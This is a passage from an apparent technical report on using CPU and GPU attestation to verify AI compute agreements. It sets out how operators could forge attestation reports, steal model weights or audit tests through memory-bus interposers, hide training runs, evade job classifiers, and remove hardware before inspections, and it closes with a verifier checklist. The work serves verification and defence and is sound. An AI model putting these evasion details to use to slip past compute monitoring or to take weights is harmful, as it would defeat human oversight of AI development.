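Timing can limit the second lie. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping was sent can't have come from more than 1,000 km away. If a verifier's computer in Singapore receives such a reply, the GPU can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't speed one up. Unpredictable variation in the time the chip takes to sign its answer makes the estimate less precise. If signing time varied by up to 50 milliseconds, the verifier would have to add 5,000 km to the maximum distance, and the test in Singapore could no longer rule out Shenzhen.

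This works only if the GPU's own key signs the reply. If software in the confidential VM signs it with a key stored in the VM's memory, an operator that can read that memory can copy the key to a computer in the approved country and ship the GPU elsewhere. Whether attacks on CPUs matter to the Chip Security Act would therefore depend on which method the Commerce Department chooses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports would also help honest owners show that they haven't diverted their chips.

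A cheater gains little here from breaking one machine, because even a stolen GPU key would let them impersonate only one GPU. A smuggled chip that stops responding would also attract attention, if the maker's sales records list it.

Chips missing from the register are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The example operator could own a second hall, almost as large as its declared one, that satellites might miss, and attestation from the first hall would not cover the second.

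### Which code or training run a server executed

For this claim, the verifier needs the CPU's measurement of the VM software that records what the GPUs do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes related work that uses TEEs to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety scores. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could also certify these scores but are far too slow.

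An attack that alters the computation defeats this claim, and so does one that forges the report.

The number of servers the operator must break depends on what it wants to falsify or hide. An evaluation of a small model might run on a single server, so breaking one machine could be enough to falsify a safety score. Hiding a training run takes far more. Each server in the example holds eight of the 10,000 GPUs, so an operator that wanted to divert a tenth of its computing power would need to break 125 servers. But if the verifier doesn't compare chip identifiers, the operator can use one stolen CPU key to sign for all of them.

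An operator might also mislead a verifier without breaking any hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement that would let chips run existing models but prohibit large-scale training. A program would classify each job to detect violations, but users might disguise training as permitted work, much as they use jailbreaks to get past chatbot filters. A genuine attestation report would show only that the classifier ran, not that its answer was correct.

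### Several parties' consent

Suppose three governments jointly control a model under the key-sharing scheme described earlier. The CPU's report is their main evidence that a server should receive their shares of the key. The server's operator can forge the report, or pass the check with a genuine report and then read the key from the VM's memory. Either way, the operator gets the whole key and can load the model on any machine.

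An attacker who breaks one server can steal the model, because every server that runs it needs the same key. SGX.Fail obtained the Secret Network's master secret in this way. The three governments would probably not notice, because reports from the operator's declared servers would look normal. The governments might learn of the theft only if somebody recognised the model elsewhere.

Even if the operator breaks the CPU, a government can still block access to the model by refusing to release its share, as long as it keeps that share off the operator's machines. But once the governments release their shares to an operator who has broken the CPU, that operator has the model permanently, even if they agreed to only a week of use. A government could also lose its share by storing it in an enclave that releases it automatically to any server with the right report, because an attack on that enclave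 might expose the share directly.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions schemes in which several parties must approve before a chip can operate. Consent built into the chips this way would fail more gradually than consent that depends on a secret model key, because defeating one chip's off-switch would free only that chip, while a leaked key works everywhere.

### Secret weights and secret tests

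Safety testing can bring two parties' secrets into one TEE, as in Beresford's attestable audits. The developer wants to protect the weights, while the auditor wants to protect the tests because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

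Breaking the CPU's protections benefits whoever controls the machine. A developer that hosts the server can read the auditor's tests, and an auditor that hosts it can copy the weights. Any attack that reads the VM's memory only has to succeed once, on one machine, and the attestation reports don't have to change.

The auditor can recover from a leak more easily than the developer can. An auditor who suspects that the tests have leaked can write new ones, and Baker and colleagues suggest running backup evaluations on separate chips, possibly with different tests. The developer can't replace copied weights without training another model. If nobody trusts the CPU, it is therefore probably safer to run the audit on the developer's machines, with tests that the auditor is willing to lose. However, the auditor then needs some other reason to believe the results.

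### Leaked secrets and false statements

A verifier can catch a false statement about a computation by repeating the work on machines under different control. However, a leaked secret cannot be made secret again, and whoever copied it has no reason to reveal that they have it.

A verifier can detect falsified training by repeating a small sample of the work. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 100,000 segments and has falsified 1% of them. Each segment the verifier picks at random has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 segments are all genuine is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By repeating 0.3% of the work, the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

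This assumes that rerunning a false segment will expose it. Training results vary slightly from run to run, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent records of computations it never performed that still pass a partial rerun, and they call for further tests to catch such records. A rerun also checks only the work the developer declared. To find undeclared work, they propose comparing the declared work with the chips' electricity use.

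The rerun has to happen somewhere both sides accept. Baker and colleagues suggest a small trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, and the developer supervises their use and restricts what information leaves the building. The verifier then has direct grounds to believe the result, and the developer can physically prevent its weights from leaving. Neither has to rely on a CPU maker's key for protection against the other. Only three of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include rerunning declared work.

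Adding operators makes false statements easier to catch but secrets easier to leak, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out. If several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but any dishonest operator who holds a shared secret can leak it.

If each of three operators has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one leaks the secret is 14%. All three would have to be dishonest to agree on a false result, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. These figures assume that the operators fail independently, which might not be true if all three use the same processor, because a hacker who knew of a flaw in it could attack all three. Repetition therefore gives a verifier more assurance if the machines have different owners and different CPUs.

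The two goals can conflict because each additional machine that repeats a computation needs the weights and the data. Multi-party computation would avoid this by dividing the data so that no single machine sees all of it, but according to the forum post, it slows the work and adds a lot of network traffic.

### Why the operator's incentives matter

Most customers of confidential computing have an operator that wants to deserve their trust. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argues in a passage quoted in the forum post that cloud companies have no business reason to steal from customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". She sees the technology's real value as making it too expensive for anyone to force a company to hand over customers' data.

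A government might still try. In 2023, US agencies issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The post argues that a company under such pressure could collect data wherever it passes through parts of the server that the company controls. It also speculates that Intel and AMD keep their chips' root keys, which a government could then demand. The letters are much weaker evidence than the published attacks, because demanding records is very different from ordering a company to attack a customer's VM. But government pressure matters more to a treaty inspector than to a commercial customer, because the state under inspection may be able to give orders to every operator on its territory.

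CNAS distinguishes three settings for on-chip checks, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A reputable cloud company with paying customers is probably minimally adversarial. A company that hides a training run from its regulator is covertly adversarial and will avoid anything that leaves a trace. A state that has decided to leave an agreement is openly adversarial. It may not care whether inspectors notice tampering, and evidence of tampering would come too late to protect weights it had already copied.

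Blockchain networks have already had to deal with operators as adversaries. According to the forum post, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had controls on who could join, beyond requiring a valid attestation report, or added some afterwards. These networks had more reason than most to want attestation to work on its own, so their reliance on other controls is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't when the operator is the adversary.

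### Does attestation only need to make cheating costly?

Defenders of attestation can accept all this and still argue that attestation only has to make cheating expensive and risky. Baker and colleagues, despite their doubts, say that existing checks built into chips may prove secure enough. Inspectors for other agreements also work with imperfect evidence, and an operator that faces a real chance of being caught may comply.

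The expense is small compared with the value of the GPUs. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, the example operator's 10,000 GPUs are worth $300 million. Parts for a DDRop interposer in every server cost $199,000, less than 0.1% of that, and the TEE.fail and Milan attacks need far less equipment.

The risk of discovery could be a stronger deterrent. If discovery meant losing the GPUs, a 1% chance of it would cost the operator $3 million on average, about 15 times the price of the interposers. The argument therefore depends on how much attestation adds to the chance of discovery. It probably adds a lot when an outsider attacks a large cloud company. The forum post calls an interposer attack "loud" in that setting because the attacker has to get past armed guards and biometric locks, work on a live system and come back for the data, and several people would know.

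An operator that steals the keys from its own servers needs far fewer accomplices, because one or two trusted technicians could do the job. Whistleblowers might still reveal the theft, but Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Attestation might still be worth having if every other way of cheating cost more. The chips alone for a hidden second hall of 10,000 GPUs would cost about $300 million, around 1,500 times as much as the interposers. Forging reports lets the operator misuse GPUs it already owns, in a building it has already declared, so a rational cheat would probably forge reports rather than hide GPUs. The argument works better for the claim about which chips exist, because the operator needs a genuine GPU for every identity it presents.

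An operator also can't be sure that a forgery will stay hidden. The verifier keeps the false reports, and a rerun, an electricity record or a former employee could contradict them years later. This risk deters an operator from lying about a computation, because the verifier can still penalize it. It is a much weaker deterrent to an operator that wants the weights, because the operator would keep them even if caught.

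The table below assumes that the operator has broken a host CPU but not a GPU, and that the verifier compares chip identifiers.

| Claim | Secrets leak | Computation altered | Evidence forged | Is one broken server enough? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist, and where they are | Existence still proven, but location fails if the VM holds the key that signs it | Existence still proven, but location software in the VM could give false answers | Existence still proven, but the operator can place GPUs in the wrong server | No, because each GPU has its own identity | Duplicate identities, slow replies to pings, chips that stop answering |
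| Which code or training run a server executed | Holds unless the CPU's attestation key leaks | Fails | Fails | Yes for a small evaluation, no for a large hidden training run | Repeating a sample of the work, electricity use |
| Keys released only with several parties' consent | Fails after the first release | Fails after the first release | Fails once the parties accept the false report | Yes | Nothing in the reports, perhaps the model's appearance elsewhere |
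| Weights or tests stayed secret | Fails | Fails if the altered software copies them out | Fails once the owner sends them to the false VM | Yes | Nothing in the reports, perhaps suspiciously good test results |

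## Measures that reduce reliance on the host CPU

A verifier cannot trust the GPU in any Nvidia server on sale without also trusting the host CPU, but can limit what an operator gains by compromising that CPU. Most of the available measures were designed for cloud customers and assume that the data center operator is honest, so a verifier has to adapt them.

### Evidence of who holds the machine

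Several schemes supply the custody information that attestation reports lack by having someone vouch for particular chips.

**Lists of approved CPUs.** The simplest scheme uses the identifier that Intel and AMD processors reveal during attestation. The verifier keeps a list of the processors it knows are in the right building (1,250 in the running example) and rejects all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and say that several blockchain projects have started to use them. The manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to one chip, so the verifier also rejects attestations signed with a key stolen from an unlisted machine. Lists also stop an attacker from diverting a connection to a server elsewhere, but they don't help if the operator attacks a listed server. Checking an identifier takes almost no effort, but someone trustworthy has to record it first.

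*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of Intel machines can also reset the identifier most often used for such lists, but not the Processor Registration ID, which is permanent. An operator might therefore extract a key, reset the machine and extract a second key under a new identity. If the operator compiled the list, one server could then count as two. An inspector can prevent this by recording the identifiers in person, including the permanent one.

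**Platform Ownership Endorsements.** Intel has turned the list into signed statements called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). The owner reads an identifier from each machine and signs a statement that the machine belongs to a named company. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the quote matches the one in the statement. The format covers only SGX and TDX. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an internet draft by three Intel engineers, describes the format. They intend the draft to be informational, not a standard.

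These statements can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and the machine would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the owner updated its records. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke one. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to keep this period short, for example by issuing new endorsements at each trust renewal.

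Resetting an Intel machine after a key theft gives it a new identifier. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that this invalidates old endorsements. But the stolen key still matches the old endorsement, so the reset protects a verifier only if the verifier rejects that endorsement.

According to Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the first version of Intel's tool could only extract the identifiers. By September 2026, *TEE Anchor* described POE as part of Intel's attestation software. Adoption lagged behind the tools. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed hosting companies and found that neither Google's TDX machines nor the bare-metal servers of OVH and OpenMetal came with a signed statement of custody. Microsoft's Azure had one, but used its own method.

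**TEE Anchor** works like POE but also covers AMD. Any organisation can act as a certificate authority, sign the identifiers of its own machines, and revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds per TDX quote, so checking all 1,250 servers one after another would add about 6.5 seconds. The software is a public prototype. It assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organisation's own machines.

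The **Proof of Cloud Alliance** is a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared record of which chip is in which building. In mid-2026 it relied on human witnesses to check each CPU, and according to the forum post, the public could not yet query the record. The post also expresses doubt that the method scales. If a witness needed ten minutes per server, checking the example operator's hall would take 208 hours, or about five working weeks. That is a lot of work for a blockchain project, but not for a treaty inspectorate. Adding a machine to the record requires a majority vote, so no member can do it alone.

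**Data Center Execution Assurance.** Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues use a second chip as well as the CPU. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records which software the machine started and signs that record. A cloud company can certify the TPMs in its own buildings. The design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), links the TPM's evidence to the CPU's:

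1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and the software that provides a virtual TPM to each VM, and stores the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of that key into its attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the CPU's quote, the TPM's signed record and the cloud company's certificate. It also checks that the CPU and the TPM recorded the same software for the VM.

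DCEA stops an operator from running a VM on its own hardware while borrowing TPM evidence from a genuine cloud server. Unlike POE, it also shows that the hypervisor is approved, which makes attacks such as TDXdown harder because they need a hostile hypervisor. Its formal proof assumes that the attacker controls only software.

The paper tests a prototype built on Google's bare-metal TDX servers, where the customer rents the whole machine, with each operation run 500 times. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds to sign its record and a virtual one about 0.3 seconds. TDX attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local machine, and comparing the two sets of evidence took about 0.2 seconds. The paper's total of roughly 0.6 seconds uses the faster figure for each step. The slower figures add up to 1.85 seconds. Either is acceptable for a verifier that checks servers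 once a week.

Hardware support is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud companies the researchers compared, only Google offered everything needed for both the managed and bare-metal versions of DCEA. DCEA doesn't currently work with SEV-SNP, because AMD's reports have no registers for software measured after the VM starts. *TEE Anchor* also argues that TPMs bring their own weaknesses, such as TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM keys that needs no physical access.

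| Scheme | Whom the verifier trusts about the machine | Processors | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved CPUs | Whoever recorded the identifiers | Intel and AMD | Usable now |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or whoever signs for it | Intel | Tools available, little adoption |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that issues the certificates | Intel and AMD, and Arm in an emulator | Public prototype |
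| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses and a majority of member organisations | Any chip with an identifier | Human witnesses only |
| DCEA | The cloud company that certifies the TPMs | Intel TDX | Prototype on Google's cloud |

None of these schemes helps if the party that vouches for a machine is also the one under suspicion. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues rely on the cloud company's concern for its reputation, and a customer of Google can reasonably do the same. But if the example operator signed endorsements for its own 1,250 servers, a regulator would learn only that the operator claims the servers as its own.

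A regulator could sign the endorsements itself, since POE allows the signer to be someone other than the owner and any organisation can issue TEE Anchor certificates. It could examine each server, sign its identifier and accept reports only from the servers it had examined. The signature would show that a report came from one of those servers, but the operator's staff could still open the server after the inspection. How far the endorsement can be trusted would therefore depend on seals and repeat visits.

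### Better memory protection

Most attacks on the memory bus work because the processor doesn't fully check what comes back from memory. Intel already sells a partial remedy, a mode called cryptographic integrity, on Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids processors. The mode adds a check value of 28 or 29 bits to every 64-byte block of memory, according to a technical paper by Intel (2026). The processor calculates the value from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and recalculates it on every read. If an attacker changes the ciphertext without knowing the key, the chance that a 28-bit value still matches is about 1 in 268 million. The processor can also detect a block that an attacker has moved to another address.

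The check still passes if the attacker restores an old block along with its old check value, because both are genuine and belong to that address. The replay in the earlier example of zeros and ones would still work.

Intel's paper lists replay protection against physical attacks as "No" with or without the integrity mode. The mode raises protection against alteration from "No" to "Partial" because it can stop attacks in which data from one VM or enclave ends up in another. Intel recommended it after Battering RAM for this reason. Because the protection is limited to such attacks, an attacker using DDRop can still forge the measurement of their own VM. Confidentiality is "Partial" with or without the mode. The encryption is still deterministic, so the mode does not protect against WireTap or TEE.fail.

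The mode slows the processor only slightly and uses little extra memory. Intel stores the check values in space that server memory reserves for correcting errors, so the processor doesn't have to fetch them separately. This leaves the memory able to correct fewer errors, and an operator running a training job for months may not want to accept that.

Software can make reading attacks harder by mixing random data into sensitive values and changing that data on every write, as Intel suggests. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so if a yes-or-no answer shares its block with 15 random bytes, an observer can no longer match the ciphertext to one of two possibilities. Adding the random data only once would still let the observer build a dictionary, just a larger one. The method suits keys and other small secrets better than model weights, which would take up twice the space if half of every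 block were random data. A verifier can require this method for the software that handles keys, since that software is part of the measurement the verifier approves.

Stopping replay requires freshness, and the known way to provide it is the tree of records that early SGX processors used. Following the tree up to its root uses memory bandwidth and adds delay, according to *SecDDR* (2022), which proposes a lower-overhead design for secure memory. If each record covers eight records or blocks below it, a tree for 512 MB of memory has 8 levels and a tree for 1 TB has 12. The larger tree also has about 2,000 times as many records, so a much smaller share of them fits in the processor's cache and the processor has to fetch them from memory much more often. The extra levels would be tolerable without this added traffic.

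Neither Intel nor AMD offers freshness for confidential VMs, so a verifier can't require it today and can only ask them to include it in future processors.

### Direct links between the CPU and the GPU

TDISP, a protocol from the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, makes the staging buffer between the VM and the GPU unnecessary by letting a VM admit a device into its protected area. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. They work in roughly the same way:

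1. Trusted firmware on the CPU checks the GPU's identity, and the two chips agree on keys that encrypt the PCIe link between them.
2. The GPU locks its settings, so the host can't change them without ending the connection.
3. The VM examines the GPU's evidence and decides whether to accept it.
4. The GPU then reads and writes the VM's private memory directly.

The hardware at each end of the link encrypts the data, which saves the driver most of its encryption work and should stop someone who reads the VM's memory from finding keys that decrypt recorded traffic. Today, a verifier has to rely on software in the VM to identify the GPU. With TDISP, the CPU's firmware also authenticates the GPU. If the CPU maker included that result in the signed report, the verifier would no longer have to rely on the VM for it.

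A direct link doesn't protect the server from a CPU whose security has been broken. Software in the VM still handles prompts and weights as plaintext in the VM's memory, and an interposer can still record their ciphertext on the memory bus. An operator that can forge the CPU's report can also forge any information in it about the GPU. The VM also has to trust the GPU more, because an accepted GPU can access private memory that it couldn't when data went through the staging buffer.

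Customers can use TDISP only if the CPU, GPU, firmware and operating system all support it. The Hopper and Blackwell systems described earlier still use staging buffers. A buyer choosing servers now can ask for TDISP support, but a verifier shouldn't count the link as protection until the operator can show it working and the attestation report identifies the GPU.

### Nvidia's own CPUs and confidential bare metal

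Nvidia also makes Arm-based server CPUs, Grace and its successor, Vera. Neither appears on Nvidia's list of supported host processors, though that list is incomplete. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks would extend confidential computing across the CPU, the GPUs and the links between them. Arm has its own design for confidential VMs, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but *TEE Anchor* could test it only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

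A server made entirely by Nvidia would still depend on its CPU, because the software that feeds the GPU would run there. But a verifier would rely on Nvidia's keys for both the CPU's and the GPU's reports, and would no longer need Intel's or AMD's. One company could bind the two chips together more tightly than two companies have managed so far. However, a flaw in Nvidia's signing system could affect the evidence for both chips at once. An Nvidia CPU would also have fewer published attacks against it than Intel's and AMD's, but mostly because researchers have had less time to study it. Before accepting one, a verifier should ask whether its memory encryption provides freshness, whether the memory modules are removable, and whether the CPU's report identifies the attached GPUs.

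Renting a whole server, known as bare metal, removes other customers and the cloud company's hypervisor from the machine. Google, OVH and OpenMetal offer bare-metal servers with TDX. On such a server, the customer's own hypervisor can be measured and checked, as in DCEA. Confidential bare metal would protect the customer's entire system without a VM. Nvidia's GPUs don't support this on the platforms covered here, so the customer still has to start a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. The operator also still controls the building, so bare metal helps a customer worried about the cloud company's software but does little for an inspector worried about the operator's technicians.

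Removing the need to trust any chip maker would require different hardware. According to the forum post, the Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs in which a chip regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The signing chip alone is a four-year project.

### Seals, start-up checks and inspections

Since the remaining attacks need someone to open the server, a verifier can try to detect the opening. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible damage or records an alarm when someone opens it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for machines outside the big clouds by combining attestation with such enclosures and their intrusion records. They compare this to Apple's checks on the servers in its private AI cloud. But Apple controls its hardware from manufacture to operation,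 and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't independently verify Apple's process.

A seal reveals only tampering that happens after an inspector applies it, so an operator that had already stolen a server's attestation key would pass every later check. On Intel machines, resetting the server after sealing it can solve this. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a machine's platform information at deployment so that nobody can use older secrets to forge reports. An inspector could open a server, check for added hardware, seal it, have it reset under supervision, and only then record its new identifiers. A key stolen before the reset would match an old identifier that isn't on the inspector's list.

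This doesn't work for AMD's Milan, because a reset can't change the root secret burned into the chip. Seals also make repairs more expensive, because someone the verifier trusts has to attend the repair or reseal the server afterwards.

Checks at start-up are cheaper but catch few of these attacks. Before Intel servers enable their TEEs, firmware compares the memory layout with a set of known-good configurations and looks for two addresses that lead to the same memory. AMD added a similar check after BadRAM. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that Battering RAM switches on its false addresses only after these checks end. The interposers used in WireTap and TEE.fail don't create false addresses, and DDRop drops writes only when the attacker triggers it. TEE.fail slowed the memory down, which a verifier might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

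An inspector who opens the case can find an interposer that a start-up check would miss. If an operator has installed interposers in 25 of its 1,250 servers and inspectors open 125 chosen at random, each altered server has a 90% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all 25 escape is roughly 0.9 to the power of 25, or 7%, so the inspectors find at least one altered server about 93% of the time. Opening about 208 servers would raise this to 99%.

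The odds are much worse if the operator alters only a few machines:

| Altered servers | Chance of finding at least one by opening 125 |
|---|---|
| 125 | Over 99.99% |
| 25 | 93% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered server, the inspectors would have to open 1,188 of the 1,250. Repeating the random inspection every month would find the server within a year 72% of the time, if the interposer stayed in place.

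Inspections are therefore better at detecting hidden training runs than at preventing model theft. To hide a training run on 1,000 GPUs, an operator has to falsify the evidence of 125 servers. If it used DDRop, which needs an interposer in every server, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. An operator that wants to copy a model needs to break only one server, and would probably have the copy before an inspector opened that machine.

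The calculation also assumes that the altered hardware is still in place during the inspection. DDRop boards take minutes to install, and removing one probably takes no longer. At ten minutes each, one technician could clear 25 servers in just over four hours, so a day's notice would defeat the inspection. Attacks that steal keys leave even less to find, because once the operator has the key, it can remove the equipment permanently.

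The verifier therefore has to count identities. If it doesn't, one key extracted from one server is enough to sign reports for all 1,250, and an inspection of 125 servers has only a 10% chance of opening the right one. If the verifier accepts each identifier only once per round of checks, and only from its own list, the operator needs a separate key from every listed server it wants to impersonate. The keys must also date from after the supervised reset, so the operator would have to break 125 seals to hide the training run, and inspectors could find the broken seals months later.

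### A checklist for the verifier

The steps below are for a verifier that distrusts the operator, in the order it would carry them out. A customer of a large cloud company can skip the inspections if it trusts what the company says about its buildings.

**Before accepting any server, require the following:**

1. A decision about which secrets the server will receive. If losing a model's weights would be unacceptable, don't release them to a machine that the operator alone controls, whatever its reports say.
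2. An inspection of every server, followed by a seal and, on Intel machines, a supervised reset. The inspector then records the identifiers of the CPU and all eight GPUs.
3. An endorsement signed by the inspectorate, which expires no later than the next planned inspection.
4. Fresh reports from the CPU and every GPU, with a hash of the GPU reports inside the CPU's report and a value that ties it to the finished network connection.
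5. The newest patch levels. For Intel this means choosing the "early" list, and for AMD it means checking the versions of both the SEV-SNP firmware and the bootloader.
6. Cryptographic integrity mode on Intel processors that have it, and random padding in the approved software that handles keys.
7. The right to open randomly chosen servers without notice, and to repeat a sample of the declared work on machines the operator doesn't control.

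**During each round of checks, refuse these:**

8. Any identifier that isn't on the inspector's list, or that appears twice.
9. Reports from AMD Milan processors as the only evidence for a claim, because an operator with the chip's root secret can forge any patch level.
10. AMD reports signed with a cloud company's shared key, which doesn't identify the chip.
11. VMs that have debug mode on or that allow live migration.
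12. A combined result that says only "pass". The verifier should read the patch level, the list of known flaws and any components without reference values.
13. Servers whose seals have broken without a recorded repair, until an inspector has examined and reset them.

**On the day that researchers publish a new break:**

14. Stop sending secrets to affected processors at once, even if the maker still lists them as trusted.
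15. Find out whether the attack reads secrets, alters computations or forges reports, and what access it needs. An attack that uses only software could already have reached every server, while one that needs an interposer may have left broken seals.
16. Search the stored reports for affected processors and patch levels, and mark the conclusions that relied on them as unconfirmed.
17. Treat every secret that an affected server received as possibly copied. Replace keys and test questions where possible, and tell the owners of model weights.
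18. Open a random sample of servers before the operator has time to remove equipment, and rerun part of the declared work.
19. Download the maker's current patch-level and revocation lists, and give the operator a date for installing the fix. If no fix exists, decide whether inspections and reruns can support the claim without the CPU's report.
20. After the fix, inspect and reset the affected Intel servers again, withdraw the old endorsements and issue new ones before releasing any secrets.
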